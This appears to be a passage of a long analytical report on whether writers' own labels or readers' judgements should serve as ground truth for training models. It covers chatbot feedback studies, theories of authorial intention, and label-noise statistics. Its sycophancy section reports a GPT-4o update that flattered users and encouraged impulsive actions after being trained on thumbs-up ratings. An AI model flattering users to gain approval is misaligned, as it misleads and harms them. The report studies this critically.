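| Recommender trained on users' answers | 10,378 | 789 | 7.52% |
| Advertising firm | 1,711 | 24 | 1.40% |

Ma and colleagues describe this as a 537% improvement. But 7.52 / 1.40 = 5.37, so the click rate was about 5.4 times as high, which is an improvement of 437%. (The published counts give a rate of 7.60% rather than 7.52%, a difference too small to matter.)

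A bigger problem is that the two kinds of advertisement differed in form. The firm supplied banners, which it chose by matching keywords, while the company had a language model rewrite its own advertisements to fit naturally into the conversation and be as helpful as possible. Users may have clicked on the rewritten advertisements because they looked like part of the answer. Both kinds also drew more clicks when they were new, and the two started on different days.

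The experiment did not test a version of the company's recommender without users' answers, so it cannot show whether those answers produced any of the extra clicks. Several of the researchers also work for the company. An independent team could settle the question by showing advertisements in the same format to two random groups of users, with only one group's recommender trained on users' labels.

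### Predicting which answers users liked

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models can predict users' reactions, which serve as the ground truth. The team, from Tencent and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, built 7,400 test cases from logs that users of a Chinese AI assistant had agreed to share. In one task, a model reads a conversation and decides whether the user was satisfied with the last answer. The user was satisfied in half of the 2,000 cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows results for 3 of the 26 models tested and for a model that the team trained on about 17,000 other reactions.

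| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on satisfied users | Accuracy on dissatisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.3% | 89.1% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 85.0% | 65.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.6% | 99.7% | 11.6% |
| Trained on users' reactions | 77.2% | 82.1% | 72.4% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the best of the 26 models, all of which were worse at recognising dissatisfied users than satisfied ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that models look for factual errors, whereas many users were unhappy because an answer was long-winded or insensitive. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points across five models when they were prompted to first infer what sort of person the user was. No other prompting method helped consistently.

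The models' lean towards predicting satisfaction may be partly sensible, because there is no reason to assume that half of all users are unhappy. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 answers displeased the user. At the accuracy in the table, Claude Opus 4.7 would correctly flag about 31 of the 50, but it would also wrongly flag about 104 of the other 950. A company could hardly use the model to identify individual unhappy users, although it might still help to compare two versions of a chatbot.

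The gold labels are also less direct than they sound. Users pressed the dislike button only 65 times in a sample of 40,000 sessions, so the team also inferred dissatisfaction from behaviour. It counted 10,337 cases in which users repeated a request and 756 in which they replied too quickly to have read the answer. Users often repeat a request because the answer failed, but they may just want another version of a poem. Language models then proposed possible test cases, scored them, and kept those where the failure seemed credible and serious. Some of the labels are therefore users' reactions that a model judged convincing, much as a linguist had vetted the sarcastic tweets.

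In the benchmark's other two tasks, models write new answers to requests that had gone badly. The users don't judge these answers; the team's trained model predicts whether they would have liked them. It predicted that they would have liked 57.1% of the answers from the best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five people also compared pairs of answers, and 83.3% of the time they chose the one the trained model had predicted the user would like, but none of them had made the requests.

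### Outsiders who rate whole conversations

Many researchers pay outsiders to rate recorded conversations instead of asking the users. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examined how consistent such ratings are. In the study, 117 crowdworkers read conversations in which one person recommends films to another, and rated 18 qualities from 1 to 5 from the perspective of the person seeking a film. Each of the 200 conversations had about five raters.

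The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the conversations themselves, rather than from strict or lenient raters and random error. For a single rater it was 0.30 for satisfaction and for the accuracy of the recommendations, but only 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging several raters improves reliability. With k raters, a single-rater reliability of r becomes

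r / (r + (1 − r) / k)

With an average of about 5.1 raters, satisfaction rises from 0.30 to 0.69 and humanness from 0.12 to 0.41. The raters also struggled to separate the 18 qualities. Someone who liked a conversation tended to give high marks for trust, usefulness and accuracy, which psychologists call a halo effect.

Müller and colleagues recommend never relying on a single rater, and warn that a model trained to match one person's ratings will mostly learn noise. The advice is sound, but their study had no ratings from the people who had asked for the films, so it cannot show whether the outsiders' averages were right. If the car owner asked for films that a nervous driver might enjoy, without explaining why, five outsiders could all praise a recommendation of *Mad Max* even if it didn't suit the owner.

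### Rare and noisy feedback

Because so few users press a feedback button, researchers also look for feedback in what users write next, such as "Great job!" or "Could you label the y-axis?" In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied such messages in two large collections of chatbot conversations. Praise was rare and did not always mean the answer was good. In one collection, many of the users who praised the chatbot did so to encourage it to continue while they tried to talk it into harmful tasks.

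The researchers then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write two sets of replacements for answers that had drawn complaints, one from scratch and one after seeing the complaints, and trained two small models on each set. Doing this for both collections gave four comparisons between the two kinds of replacement. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short tasks, training on the answers written after seeing the complaints gave better results in three of the four. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, it gave worse results in all four, by 4 to 20 points.

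Some of this noise came from the researchers' automatic method for finding feedback rather than from the users. On conversations the researchers had labelled by hand, the method found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

The choice of judge matters too, since GPT-4 scored both benchmarks and no users did. In a separate direct comparison of the two kinds of new answer, a reward model rated the one that used the complaint higher 19% of the time when given only the original request, and 48% of the time when also given the complaint. If the car owner had replied "Make it friendlier", a judge who never saw that reply might well mark the friendlier message down for leaving out the dent.

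In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that this kind of judging explains why feedback had looked unhelpful. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had a model insert four kinds of error, such as removing a vital condition from a database command. The same model and a smaller one then revised the faulty answers, with or without feedback about the error. Both models also revised 1,000 answers that real users had complained about.

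| Answers | Revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between the two revisions. For real complaints, it chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time when the larger model wrote the revisions and 54% when the smaller model did. For inserted errors, the figures were 54.6% and 80.9%. Gemini could also call a tie, so it did not choose the worse answer in all the remaining cases.

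The results for inserted errors are more convincing than those for real complaints, because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. For real complaints, the researchers used a model to check whether each revision addressed the complaint, and counted the problem as "fixed" if it did. A revision written with the complaint in view will tend to pass that check. The model's verdicts also agreed poorly with a human check (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for inserted errors).

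Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed about half of the real complaints because those applied only to the person who made them. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Other people who ask for pasta may not want a vegan recipe, so the complaint would make a poor general training label, but the chatbot needed that information to help this particular user.

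### Answers that users like too much

Users know what they wanted, but they have no special knowledge of whether an answer is true. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses which of two answers with web citations users prefer. More citations made an answer more popular, and irrelevant citations helped almost as much as those that supported the claim (the estimated effects were 0.27 and 0.29, where 0 means no effect). *SciArena* (2025) reports that users of a similar platform for questions about scientific literature preferred citations that matched the claims, and that the length of an answer swayed them less than half as much as it swayed Search Arena users. They may have known their subjects well enough to notice a bad citation.

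Users can also approve of an answer because it flatters them. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it within days. The update flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

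Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new version, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's admission is unusually direct for a developer, but it does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment.

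*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a controlled comparison in which participants discussed a personal conflict with either a flattering model or a more neutral one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. If the car owner asked whether the brother had behaved badly, a chatbot that simply agreed might get a thumbs-up and prolong the quarrel.

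In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Evidence in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that waiting for later feedback would solve only part of the problem. The study examined conversations in which a chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and found that users gave them more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were well below average where a value judgement or action actually seemed to have been distorted, perhaps because people came to regret what they had done. But ratings were above average where a user's beliefs seemed to have been distorted, perhaps because people who have accepted a false belief have no reason to complain about it.

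Users' approval of chatbot answers is still useful for predicting which other answers they will approve of. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained to predict when users will react to an answer with a heart. Across ten updates to a chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users. According to the paper, the reward model would mainly favour a positive tone if used alone, and should be combined with separate checks of accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

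### The same choice three days later

People may change their minds even about answers they judged sincerely. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, a model had written one answer with notes about the person and the other without them. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

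| First choice | Preferred the same answer again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Clear preferences should last longer than slight ones, but with so few people the difference between 73.9% and 58.6% could be due to chance. Participants could answer "about the same", which counted as a change, so random choices would have matched less than half the time.

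A repeat rate of 73.9% may make users look less reliable than they are. Suppose a person has a settled preference but picks the wrong answer 15% of the time, through haste or a passing mood. The two choices will match if both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

So we would expect a repeat rate of about 74% if each choice reflected the person's settled preference 85% of the time. The same calculation for slight preferences gives about 70%. Some people may also have changed their minds for good reasons, such as having tried the advice in the meantime.

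InstructGPT's hired labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, roughly as often as these users agreed with themselves. The tasks were too different for a firm conclusion, and neither figure is evidence that strangers know what a user wants. A language model given the same notes about each person matched the users' clear preferences only 59.6% of the time, and it chose the personalised answers much more often than the users did. A model trained on other users' choices reached 72.8%, still well below the 85% that a perfect judge of settled preferences might achieve.

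## Whether a writer's intention settles what a text means

Counting how often a writer and a careful reader disagree about a text cannot show which of them is right. Philosophers and literary critics have argued since the 1940s about whether the writer's intention determines what a text means, usually with poems and novels in mind.

Their positions are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose the owner of the dented car had posted only one sentence: "My brother took great care of my car." The owner meant it sarcastically, thinking of the empty tank and the dent, but every reader took it as praise.

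### Speaker meaning and sentence meaning

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, sentence meaning is the general meaning a sentence has no matter who uses it, and speaker meaning is what someone means by it on a particular occasion. Grice thought speaker meaning depended entirely on the speaker's intentions. The sentence about the brother is praise in its sentence meaning, but its speaker meaning seems to be a complaint.

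In *Meaning* (1957), Grice works out which intentions a person needs in order to mean something. He starts with a simple condition, finds cases that satisfy it but involve no meaning, and adds conditions to exclude them. His cases include a planted handkerchief and a compromising photograph, but the car example can illustrate every step. Suppose the owner wants their father to believe that the door is dented.

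1. The owner intends the father to form the belief. The owner parks with the damaged side facing the path, so that the father will see the dent and think he noticed it by himself. The father now believes it, but the owner has not told him anything.
2. The owner also intends the father to recognise this intention. The owner leads him to the car and stands beside the door. The father understands why he is there, but he would believe in the dent just as firmly if he had come across it by accident. The owner has shown him the dent, which is still different from telling him about it.
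3. The owner also intends this recognition to help convince the father. The owner phones him and says, "The door's dented." The father cannot see the car, so he has no reason to believe in the dent unless he recognises that the owner is trying to inform him. Only now has the owner meant something in Grice's sense.

For a request, the intended effect is an action instead of a belief, but the structure is the same.

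Grice adds that people who rely on having their intention recognized must think there is some chance that it will be. So the owner could have meant the one-line post as a complaint only if they thought some reader might recognize the sarcasm. If the owner knew that nobody could, the sarcasm was a private joke and not part of what they meant by the post.

Grice also counts only a speaker's primary intention. If the owner mentioned the dent hoping the father would pay for the repair, that hope is not part of what "The door's dented" meant. Asking people what they wanted a message to achieve is therefore different from asking what they meant by it.

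A listener has to infer a speaker's intention from evidence. Grice observes that we presume people intend what their words normally convey unless we have good reason to think otherwise. Context settles many doubtful cases. For example, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire does not want a bicycle pump. Sometimes we ask the speaker afterwards, but in the hardest cases, such as a philosopher explaining an unclear passage, Grice thinks the answer is less like a memory than a decision about how to take the words. So even if a writer's intention at the time settles what the writer meant, a later report of it can be wrong, either because it reflects such a decision or because people make ordinary mistakes about their own minds.

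### The case against the author as judge

Both sides accept that authors mean things by what they write, but they disagree about whether an author's intention also settles what the text means. *The Intentional Fallacy* (Wimsatt and Beardsley, 1954; first published in 1946) argues that the author's intention is "neither available nor desirable" as a standard for judging a literary work. Wimsatt and Beardsley state this as a claim about whether a poem succeeds, but they also apply it to what poems mean.

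Wimsatt and Beardsley's main argument is a dilemma. If a poet succeeded in carrying out an intention, it can be found in the poem, and nobody needs to ask the poet. If the poet failed, letters and interviews can reveal what the poet hoped to do, but that is not in the poem. They add that a poem belongs to the public once the poet releases it, because its language belongs to the public. Dictionaries, grammar and other literature are public evidence of its meaning, whereas a diary entry about the poet's mood is private.

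Wimsatt and Beardsley give the example of a poem by John Donne in which the "moving of th'earth" brings harm and fear. A critic who knew of Donne's interest in astronomy took this as a reference to the new theory that the earth travels round the sun. Wimsatt and Beardsley reply that the earth's orbit is smooth and never stops, while the poem describes a frightening event that is over, which fits an earthquake much better.

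They are probably right about the line, but this is weak support for their theory, because the same details are also good evidence that Donne himself had an earthquake in mind. Irvin (2006), in *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning*, notes that the work is usually the best evidence of its author's intention, so a critic who cares about intention has good reason to read closely.

Wimsatt and Beardsley's other example separates the two positions more clearly. A line about mermaids in T. S. Eliot's "The Love Song of J. Alfred Prufrock" resembles a line by Donne. Eliot was alive when their essay appeared, so a critic could have written to ask him whether he had Donne in mind. They argue that even a clear answer would have nothing to do with the poem. In their view, the critic should ask whether an allusion to Donne makes sense in the poem, and accept that the text may not settle it.

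Irony is a harder case for Wimsatt and Beardsley. Many readers took Daniel Defoe's pamphlet *The Shortest Way with the Dissenters* as a sincere attack on Protestants outside the Church of England. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation*, critics of Wimsatt and Beardsley argue that only Defoe's intention makes the pamphlet ironic. Beardsley replied that irony must be possible to understand, and that there is no reason to call a text ironic if its writer could not imagine anyone taking it that way. This is close to Grice's condition, but Grice was defining what a speaker means, while Beardsley denied that the speaker's intention settles what a text means.

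Wimsatt and Beardsley also make an exception for practical messages, which they say succeed "if and only if we correctly infer the intention". A request to a chatbot is a practical message, and so are most posts that ask for advice or report news to friends. Wimsatt and Beardsley's argument against consulting authors therefore does not apply to much of the text in these datasets.

### The case for the author

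The literary scholar E. D. Hirsch defended the view that the author's intention settles what a text means in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967) and *The Aims of Interpretation* (1976). He starts from the fact that the same words can carry many meanings. Irvin quotes his example: "My car ran out of gas" could mean "My Pullman dashed from a cloud of argon", if "car" means a railway carriage. Something other than the words has to select one meaning, and Hirsch thinks only a person can do that. Public Discourse, an online journal, quotes his conclusion that a text must represent "somebody's meaning—if not the author's, then the critic's". But if each critic supplies a meaning, the argument goes, no critic's reading is more correct than another's, and interpretation cannot produce knowledge.

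Hirsch recalls a theorist who denied that correct interpretation was possible and then complained that Hirsch had misinterpreted the theorist's own writings.

Hirsch distinguishes the author's meaning from significance, which is the relation between that meaning and something else, such as another period or set of values. He does this to keep later uses of a text from changing what its author meant. The scientist who wrote that other researchers now use patterns of DNA damage to authenticate ancient samples was describing the earlier paper's significance, because its authors could not have meant this later use when they wrote their abstract.

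The Pullman example is less persuasive than it looks. Irvin points out that conventions may be strong enough to give most sentences a default meaning, and hardly anyone who reads about a car without gas thinks of a railway carriage in a cloud of argon. Hirsch's argument also supports having a fixed standard more than it supports making the author that standard. The majority verdict of ten named readers would be just as definite, and easier to check. Hirsch partly concedes this, accepting that nothing in a text forces readers to look for the author's meaning and treating the decision to do so as an ethical choice. But Hirsch maintains that the author's meaning is the only practical standard for anyone who wants knowledge.

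Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels made a stronger claim in *Against Theory* (1982). As *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* explains, they argued that an author's intention and a text's meaning are identical, so literary theorists had invented a problem by asking how the two are related. Their best-known example is a poem that appears in the sand as a wave draws back. Walkers who believe somebody wrote it can ask what it means. If they become convinced that the water made the marks by accident, they should conclude that the marks only look like words.

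The standard reply, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the example may show that marks need an author to mean anything, but not that they mean whatever the author intended. Similarly, a shot at goal requires someone to kick the ball, but the ball does not always go where the player aimed.

Even if Knapp and Michaels are right, their view doesn't help much in choosing between an author's label and a reader's. If meaning and intention are the same thing, telling a reader to look for the intention is just telling them to look for the meaning. The reader still has to decide how much weight to give the words, the circumstances and what the author later reports.

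### Words that mean whatever the speaker chooses

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that by "glory" he meant "a nice knock-down argument". When she objects that the word doesn't mean that, he replies that a word means just what he chooses it to mean. If intention alone determines what a word means, it is hard to explain why he is wrong.

One problem Irvin describes with letting intention decide everything is that nobody could ever use a word incorrectly. A writer who confuses broccoli with cauliflower and writes "cauliflower" would have written a text that means broccoli. Yet people who make such slips usually admit the mistake when corrected. Irvin compares writing to pole vaulting, where a vaulter can fail to clear the bar even though everyone can see what they were trying to do.

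The other problem with letting intention settle meaning is that a text could then have a meaning no reader could discover. William Carlos Williams wrote a short poem about eating someone's plums. If he had privately meant peaches, nothing in the poem would reveal it, and every careful reader would be wrong about the fruit.

Grice's account already rules out Humpty Dumpty's "glory". Humpty Dumpty tells Alice that of course she does not know what he means until he tells her, so he did not expect her to recognise his intention when he used the word. Many philosophers who give intention a role in the meaning of texts add a similar limit. Under moderate intentionalism, the author's intention settles the meaning if it succeeds, and otherwise convention and context do, so the writer who confused the vegetables wrote about cauliflower.

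Philosophers disagree about what counts as successfully expressing an intended meaning. On a lenient test, the meaning only has to fit reasonably well with the rest of the text. This would still rule out an announcement by Agatha Christie that Hercule Poirot was secretly a Martian, because nothing in the novels connects with that idea, even though nothing contradicts it. On a stricter test, the intended meaning must be the one a well-informed audience would be most likely to grasp.

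The strict test also deals with a problem about irony that the philosopher Daniel Nathan raised. Suppose an intention counts only if it selects a meaning the language permits. If the permitted meanings always include the opposite of the literal one, a writer can make any sentence ironic just by privately intending it. If they never include it, irony is impossible. The strict test avoids both results by considering the context, so "My brother took great care of my car" can be ironic beside a photograph of the dented car without being ironic everywhere else.

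### The best guess of an informed audience

Hypothetical intentionalism holds that the correct reading of a work is the best hypothesis an appropriate audience would form about what the author intended, even if the author actually intended something else. Tolhurst proposed a version in 1979, and the philosopher Jerrold Levinson developed the best-known one.

Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* recommends that poor Irish families sell their children as food. Readers who know something about Swift and the Ireland of his day conclude that he was attacking heartless attitudes to the poor. The work means what these readers conclude rather than what it literally recommends.

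Tolhurst's audience was the readers the author had in mind. But an author may write for two friends who share a secret, and then the meaning is almost as private as Humpty Dumpty's. Levinson therefore uses an ideal audience, much like a careful reader, that knows the language, the author's other works and the public facts about the author, but does not rely on private diaries.

Readers are still trying to work out what the writer intended, not which meaning they like best or which one a dictionary allows. But their answer is correct if it is the one the public evidence best supports, even if the writer meant something else. The standard is a careful reader's judgement about what the writer intended.

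Levinson does let the author's actual intention settle one question, which is what kind of work a text is. The same words mean different things in a shopping list and in an experimental story. If this extends to ordinary posts, a Reddit poster could settle whether a TL;DR line was a joke or a summary, but not what the joke meant.

The main objection is that the best hypothesis can be false. Careful readers of the full post about the car would take its last line, "So proud of him", as sarcasm. Suppose they later see a private message from that evening in which the owner is delighted that the brother is driving again. The philosopher Noël Carroll asks why anyone should keep a hypothesis about an intention after learning that it is wrong. As Irvin explains, Carroll also argues that an intention the author never had cannot have caused anything in the text, so it is a poor explanation of why the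 text is as it is.

Levinson replies that the hypothesis was only a way to reach a different kind of meaning, which is what the line meant as a public utterance. An informed audience's best hypothesis constitutes that meaning, so readers who called the line sarcastic were right about it even though they were wrong about what the owner meant.

The reply is consistent and explains why new private evidence need not change a published work's meaning. It also means that hypothetical intentionalism cannot justify using readers' labels as a record of what writers meant. A researcher who wants to know whether the owner was proud should correct the label when the private message turns up.

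Philosophers still disagree about whether a writer's intention settles what a text means. Song (2025), in *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism*, defends hypothetical intentionalism against the charge that it arbitrarily excludes the author's own statements, and finds it more plausible than theories based on actual intention. But Song thinks it has trouble explaining what is true within a story. Theories based on actual intention remain the most popular, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Levinson (2010), in *Defending Hypothetical Intentionalism*, presents the view as a theory of literature and film, so applying it to a Reddit post extends it.

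### Verdicts on the unrecognised sarcasm

All the readers missed the sarcasm in "My brother took great care of my car", perhaps because nothing public revealed the damage, or perhaps because they had not seen a photograph of the dent that the owner had posted the day before. The table gives the verdict for each case, using the strict test of success for moderate intentionalism.

| View | Nothing public reveals the damage | The owner had posted a photograph |
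|---|---|---|
| Grice, on what the owner meant | A complaint, if the owner thought someone might catch on | A complaint |
| Wimsatt and Beardsley, if the sentence were a poem | Praise | Praise |
| Hirsch | A complaint | A complaint |
| Knapp and Michaels | A complaint | A complaint |
| Moderate intentionalism | Praise | A complaint |
| Levinson | Praise | A complaint |

Wimsatt and Beardsley would treat the real post as a practical message, so they would say it failed because readers inferred the wrong intention. The verdict for Hirsch assumes that English allows people to use such a sentence ironically. If it did not, Nathan's difficulty would apply and the sentence would have no meaning at all.

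The photograph changes the verdict under both moderate intentionalism and Levinson's view because both depend on what an informed audience would conclude, rather than what the post's actual readers concluded. Even if hurried labellers who saw only the sentence all agreed, their vote would not settle its meaning on either view. Most of the readers who missed sarcastic tweets in the studies were in that position.

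When nothing public reveals the damage, the views differ on what the post means but not on any fact. The owner intended a complaint, the words express praise, and readers believed the praise. A dataset can record all three in separate columns without deciding which to call the post's meaning.

Choosing between what a writer meant and what readers would take the text to mean requires a reason from outside the text. Suppose a car owner whose brother has dented the car posts sarcastically that he is a great driver. A friend believes the post and lends the brother another car, which he also dents. The friend can fairly blame the owner for the misleading post, and "I was being sarcastic" is a poor defence when nobody could have known. But if the friend wants to know what the owner really thinks of the brother's driving, the friend needs to know the post was sarcastic.

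## What the cases share and what a model learns from author labels

A model trained on author labels has to predict the label the writer would give, usually from the text alone. How well it can do this depends on what the label describes, what the writer knew and stood to gain, how soon the writer gave the label, and whether anyone can check it.

| Case | What the label is about | What only the writer knows | What a favourable label gains the writer | Delay | Independent standard |
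|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of posts | What the text says | The story behind the post | Very little | None | The post itself |
| Scientific abstracts | What the study found | Unpublished results | Publication and readers | None | In trials, the primary outcome |
| Sarcasm | What the writer meant | The intention | Very little | None for hashtags, days or more for surveys | None |
| Emotions | What the writer felt or expressed | The feeling and its cause | Seeming calmer or kinder | Seconds to nine years | None |
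| Personality and motives | The person | Thoughts, feelings and history | Seeming clever or kind | No text involved | Tests and recorded behaviour, for some traits |
| Search results | Whether a page helps | The purpose of the search | Nothing | None at Bing, longer in Google's experiments | None for the searcher's need |
| Chatbot answers | Whether the answer suits the user | What the user wanted | Nothing, though flattery can win a good rating | Seconds to days | For facts in the answer only |

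In the last two rows, the "writer" is the person who made the request, and the delay runs from the request.

In every case, the writer knows something the reader doesn't, but that knowledge helps only if it bears on the question, as the car owner's summary showed. Self-interest is strongest in the abstracts, though trials at least have an independent standard.

### What goes into each label

A simple model captures the difference between the two kinds of label:

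author label = f(text, private information, distortion)

reader label = g(text, public context)

Private information is anything that bears on the right answer but is missing from both the text and its public context. Distortion is anything that moves the label away from the right answer, such as haste, a faulty memory, a misread question or a wish to look good. Ma and colleagues add that two authors can understand the same label differently. Real readers also make mistakes, though few if they are careful.

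Suppose car owners rate their annoyance from 0 to 10, and people who write posts like the one about the dented car feel 7 on average. The crash lowers this owner's annoyance to 2. Because the question on the form is about what the post expresses, the owner answers 3 instead of 2. The label is 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, while a careful reader would say 7.

A model that sees only the text must give the same prediction, q, for every post that looks the same. If the author labels for those posts average m, then

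average squared error = spread of the labels around m + (m − q)²

The model cannot change the spread, so it does best by setting q equal to m. Most classifiers instead predict probabilities and minimize a different measure of error. If a share p of the labels are "yes", the average error is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Either way, the model learns the average author label for texts of that kind.

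Private information cancels out in this average because some owners are less annoyed than their posts suggest and others are more annoyed. Distortion cancels out only if it pushes some labels up and others down. If the form's wording adds one point to everybody's answer, the model learns 8 instead of 7.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 100 people each write about a dented car and end with "So proud of him." The posts look identical, but 30 of the writers meant the line sarcastically. A classifier that sees only the text has to treat all 100 alike. It is right 70 times if it always answers "sincere" and 30 times if it always answers "sarcastic". If it answers "sarcastic" at random for a share s of the posts, its expected accuracy is

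0.3s + 0.7(1 − s) = 0.7 − 0.4s

so guessing only makes it worse. No text-only classifier can expect to exceed 70% on such posts, however large it is and however many examples it has seen. A careful reader with nothing but the text faces the same limit.

More information about each writer can raise the maximum accuracy. Suppose the model also sees earlier posts, which show that 40 of the writers joke constantly. Of those 40, 25 were being sarcastic, as were 5 of the other 60. If the model labels the 40 jokers sarcastic and the rest sincere, it is right 25 + 55 = 80 times out of 100.

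The ceiling is hard to find in practice because real posts are rarely identical. A low score against author labels may mean that the model is weak or that the texts don't contain the answer. One way to find out which is to give the model facts that the writers left out, as Bagdon and colleagues did.

### A bias that more data do not remove

Suppose authors describe 40% of failed trials as successes, and a model learns to predict the authors' verdict from the results. If the failed trials all look alike, the model learns that a failed trial has a 40% chance of being a success. Its estimate would usually fall between 30% and 50% with 100 failed trials, and between 39% and 41% with 10,000. The extra data bring the estimate closer to the rate at which authors mislabel failed trials, although the correct answer is 0%.

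The effect on users depends on how the model turns probabilities into verdicts. If it picks verdicts at random in proportion to their probabilities, it will call 40% of failed trials successes. If it always picks the likelier verdict, it will call them all failures, and the bias won't show in its answers.

That result requires authors to spin all kinds of failed trials equally often, which is unlikely because some failed trials offer more encouraging material than others. Suppose half of 1,000 failed trials have a promising secondary outcome, and all the spin occurs in that half.

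| Failed trials | Number | Authors say "success" | Model says "success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a promising secondary outcome | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| Without one | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 (40%) | 500 (50%) |

The model is now more biased than the authors who supplied its labels. Testing it against authors' labels on new trials would not reveal this bias. On trials like these, it would match the authors 900 times out of 1,000, while a model that correctly called every trial a failure would match them only 600 times.

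In both the sarcasm data and the trial data, a model learns from similar texts whose labels split 70 to 30 or 60 to 40. The sarcasm labels are correct, but the posts don't contain enough information to determine them. Many of the trial labels are wrong, even though the reports contain the information needed to correct them. The labels alone don't show which problem a dataset has, so for trials someone has to check a sample of them against the primary outcomes.

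### Why a model can match readers better than writers

If another 100 posts all look like the original car post, but 60 of the writers were annoyed and 40 were relieved, a model trained on their labels predicts "annoyed" every time. A reader who judges by the wording answers "annoyed" for 90 of the posts and gives a different answer for the other 10 through random error.

| Compared | Expected matches out of 100 |
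|---|---|
| Model and reader | 90 |
| Model and writers | 60 |
| Reader and writers | 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 |

The model agrees most with the reader, although its training included no reader labels. Both rely on what the wording usually means, without information about which writers meant something else. The Vent experiment produced the same order of agreement, though pooling five readers' answers exaggerated the model's agreement with them.

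*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, offers some evidence that readers rely on wording. It compares participants' own emotion labels with those of three outsiders. The label "desire" came from outsiders alone in 91% of cases, and "gratitude" in 56%. The outsiders may have responded to words such as "want" and "thank you", though people often thank a company out of politeness.

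A model trained on writers' labels can beat readers if the readers miss a feeling that most writers share. If 70 of 100 people who report a flat tyre are angry and readers notice no anger, the model should learn to predict anger and be right more often. The WRIME models did not do this, but anger was rare in that dataset.

### Invented details

A summariser trained by imitation also learns averages. Given the article and the summary so far, it learns how often the reference writers chose each possible next word.

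*Learning with Rejection for Abstractive Text Summarization* (Cao, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from XSum, a dataset of BBC news articles. A journalist's one-sentence summary of a story about a planned cancer research centre mentions £12.8m of government money, a figure missing from the article. BART, trained on such summaries, produced six candidate summaries in which the University of Manchester received £3.5m, £1.3m, £1.2m, £1.5m, £5m and £4.5m. The model had learned that journalists tend to name a sum in this kind of story. The journalist knew the sum from outside the article, but the model had only the article, so it generated plausible numbers.

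Cao and colleagues changed the training so that the model could reject a name or number instead of having to make it probable. When selecting a summary, the program penalised candidates containing names or numbers the model was likely to reject. It chose a sentence saying that details of the centre had been revealed, without giving a sum. Across the test set, an automatic checker judged 43.4% of summaries faithful, up from 34.6%.

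In an earlier study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues measured how common the problem was in XSum. XSum's references are author labels, because each is the introductory sentence the journalist wrote for the article. Three judges checked summaries of 500 articles and found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' sentences and in 73.1% to 79.3% of the summaries by four models trained on such sentences. The models added material about as often as the journalists did, but they lacked the journalists' knowledge. All three judges confirmed the unsupported content as true in only 7.8% of the best model's summaries. The team presumed the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

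Similar rates do not prove that the references caused the models to invent information. The models also misrepresented information from the article in 16.9% to 19.9% of their summaries, compared with 7.4% of the journalists' summaries, so the references do not explain all of the models' errors.

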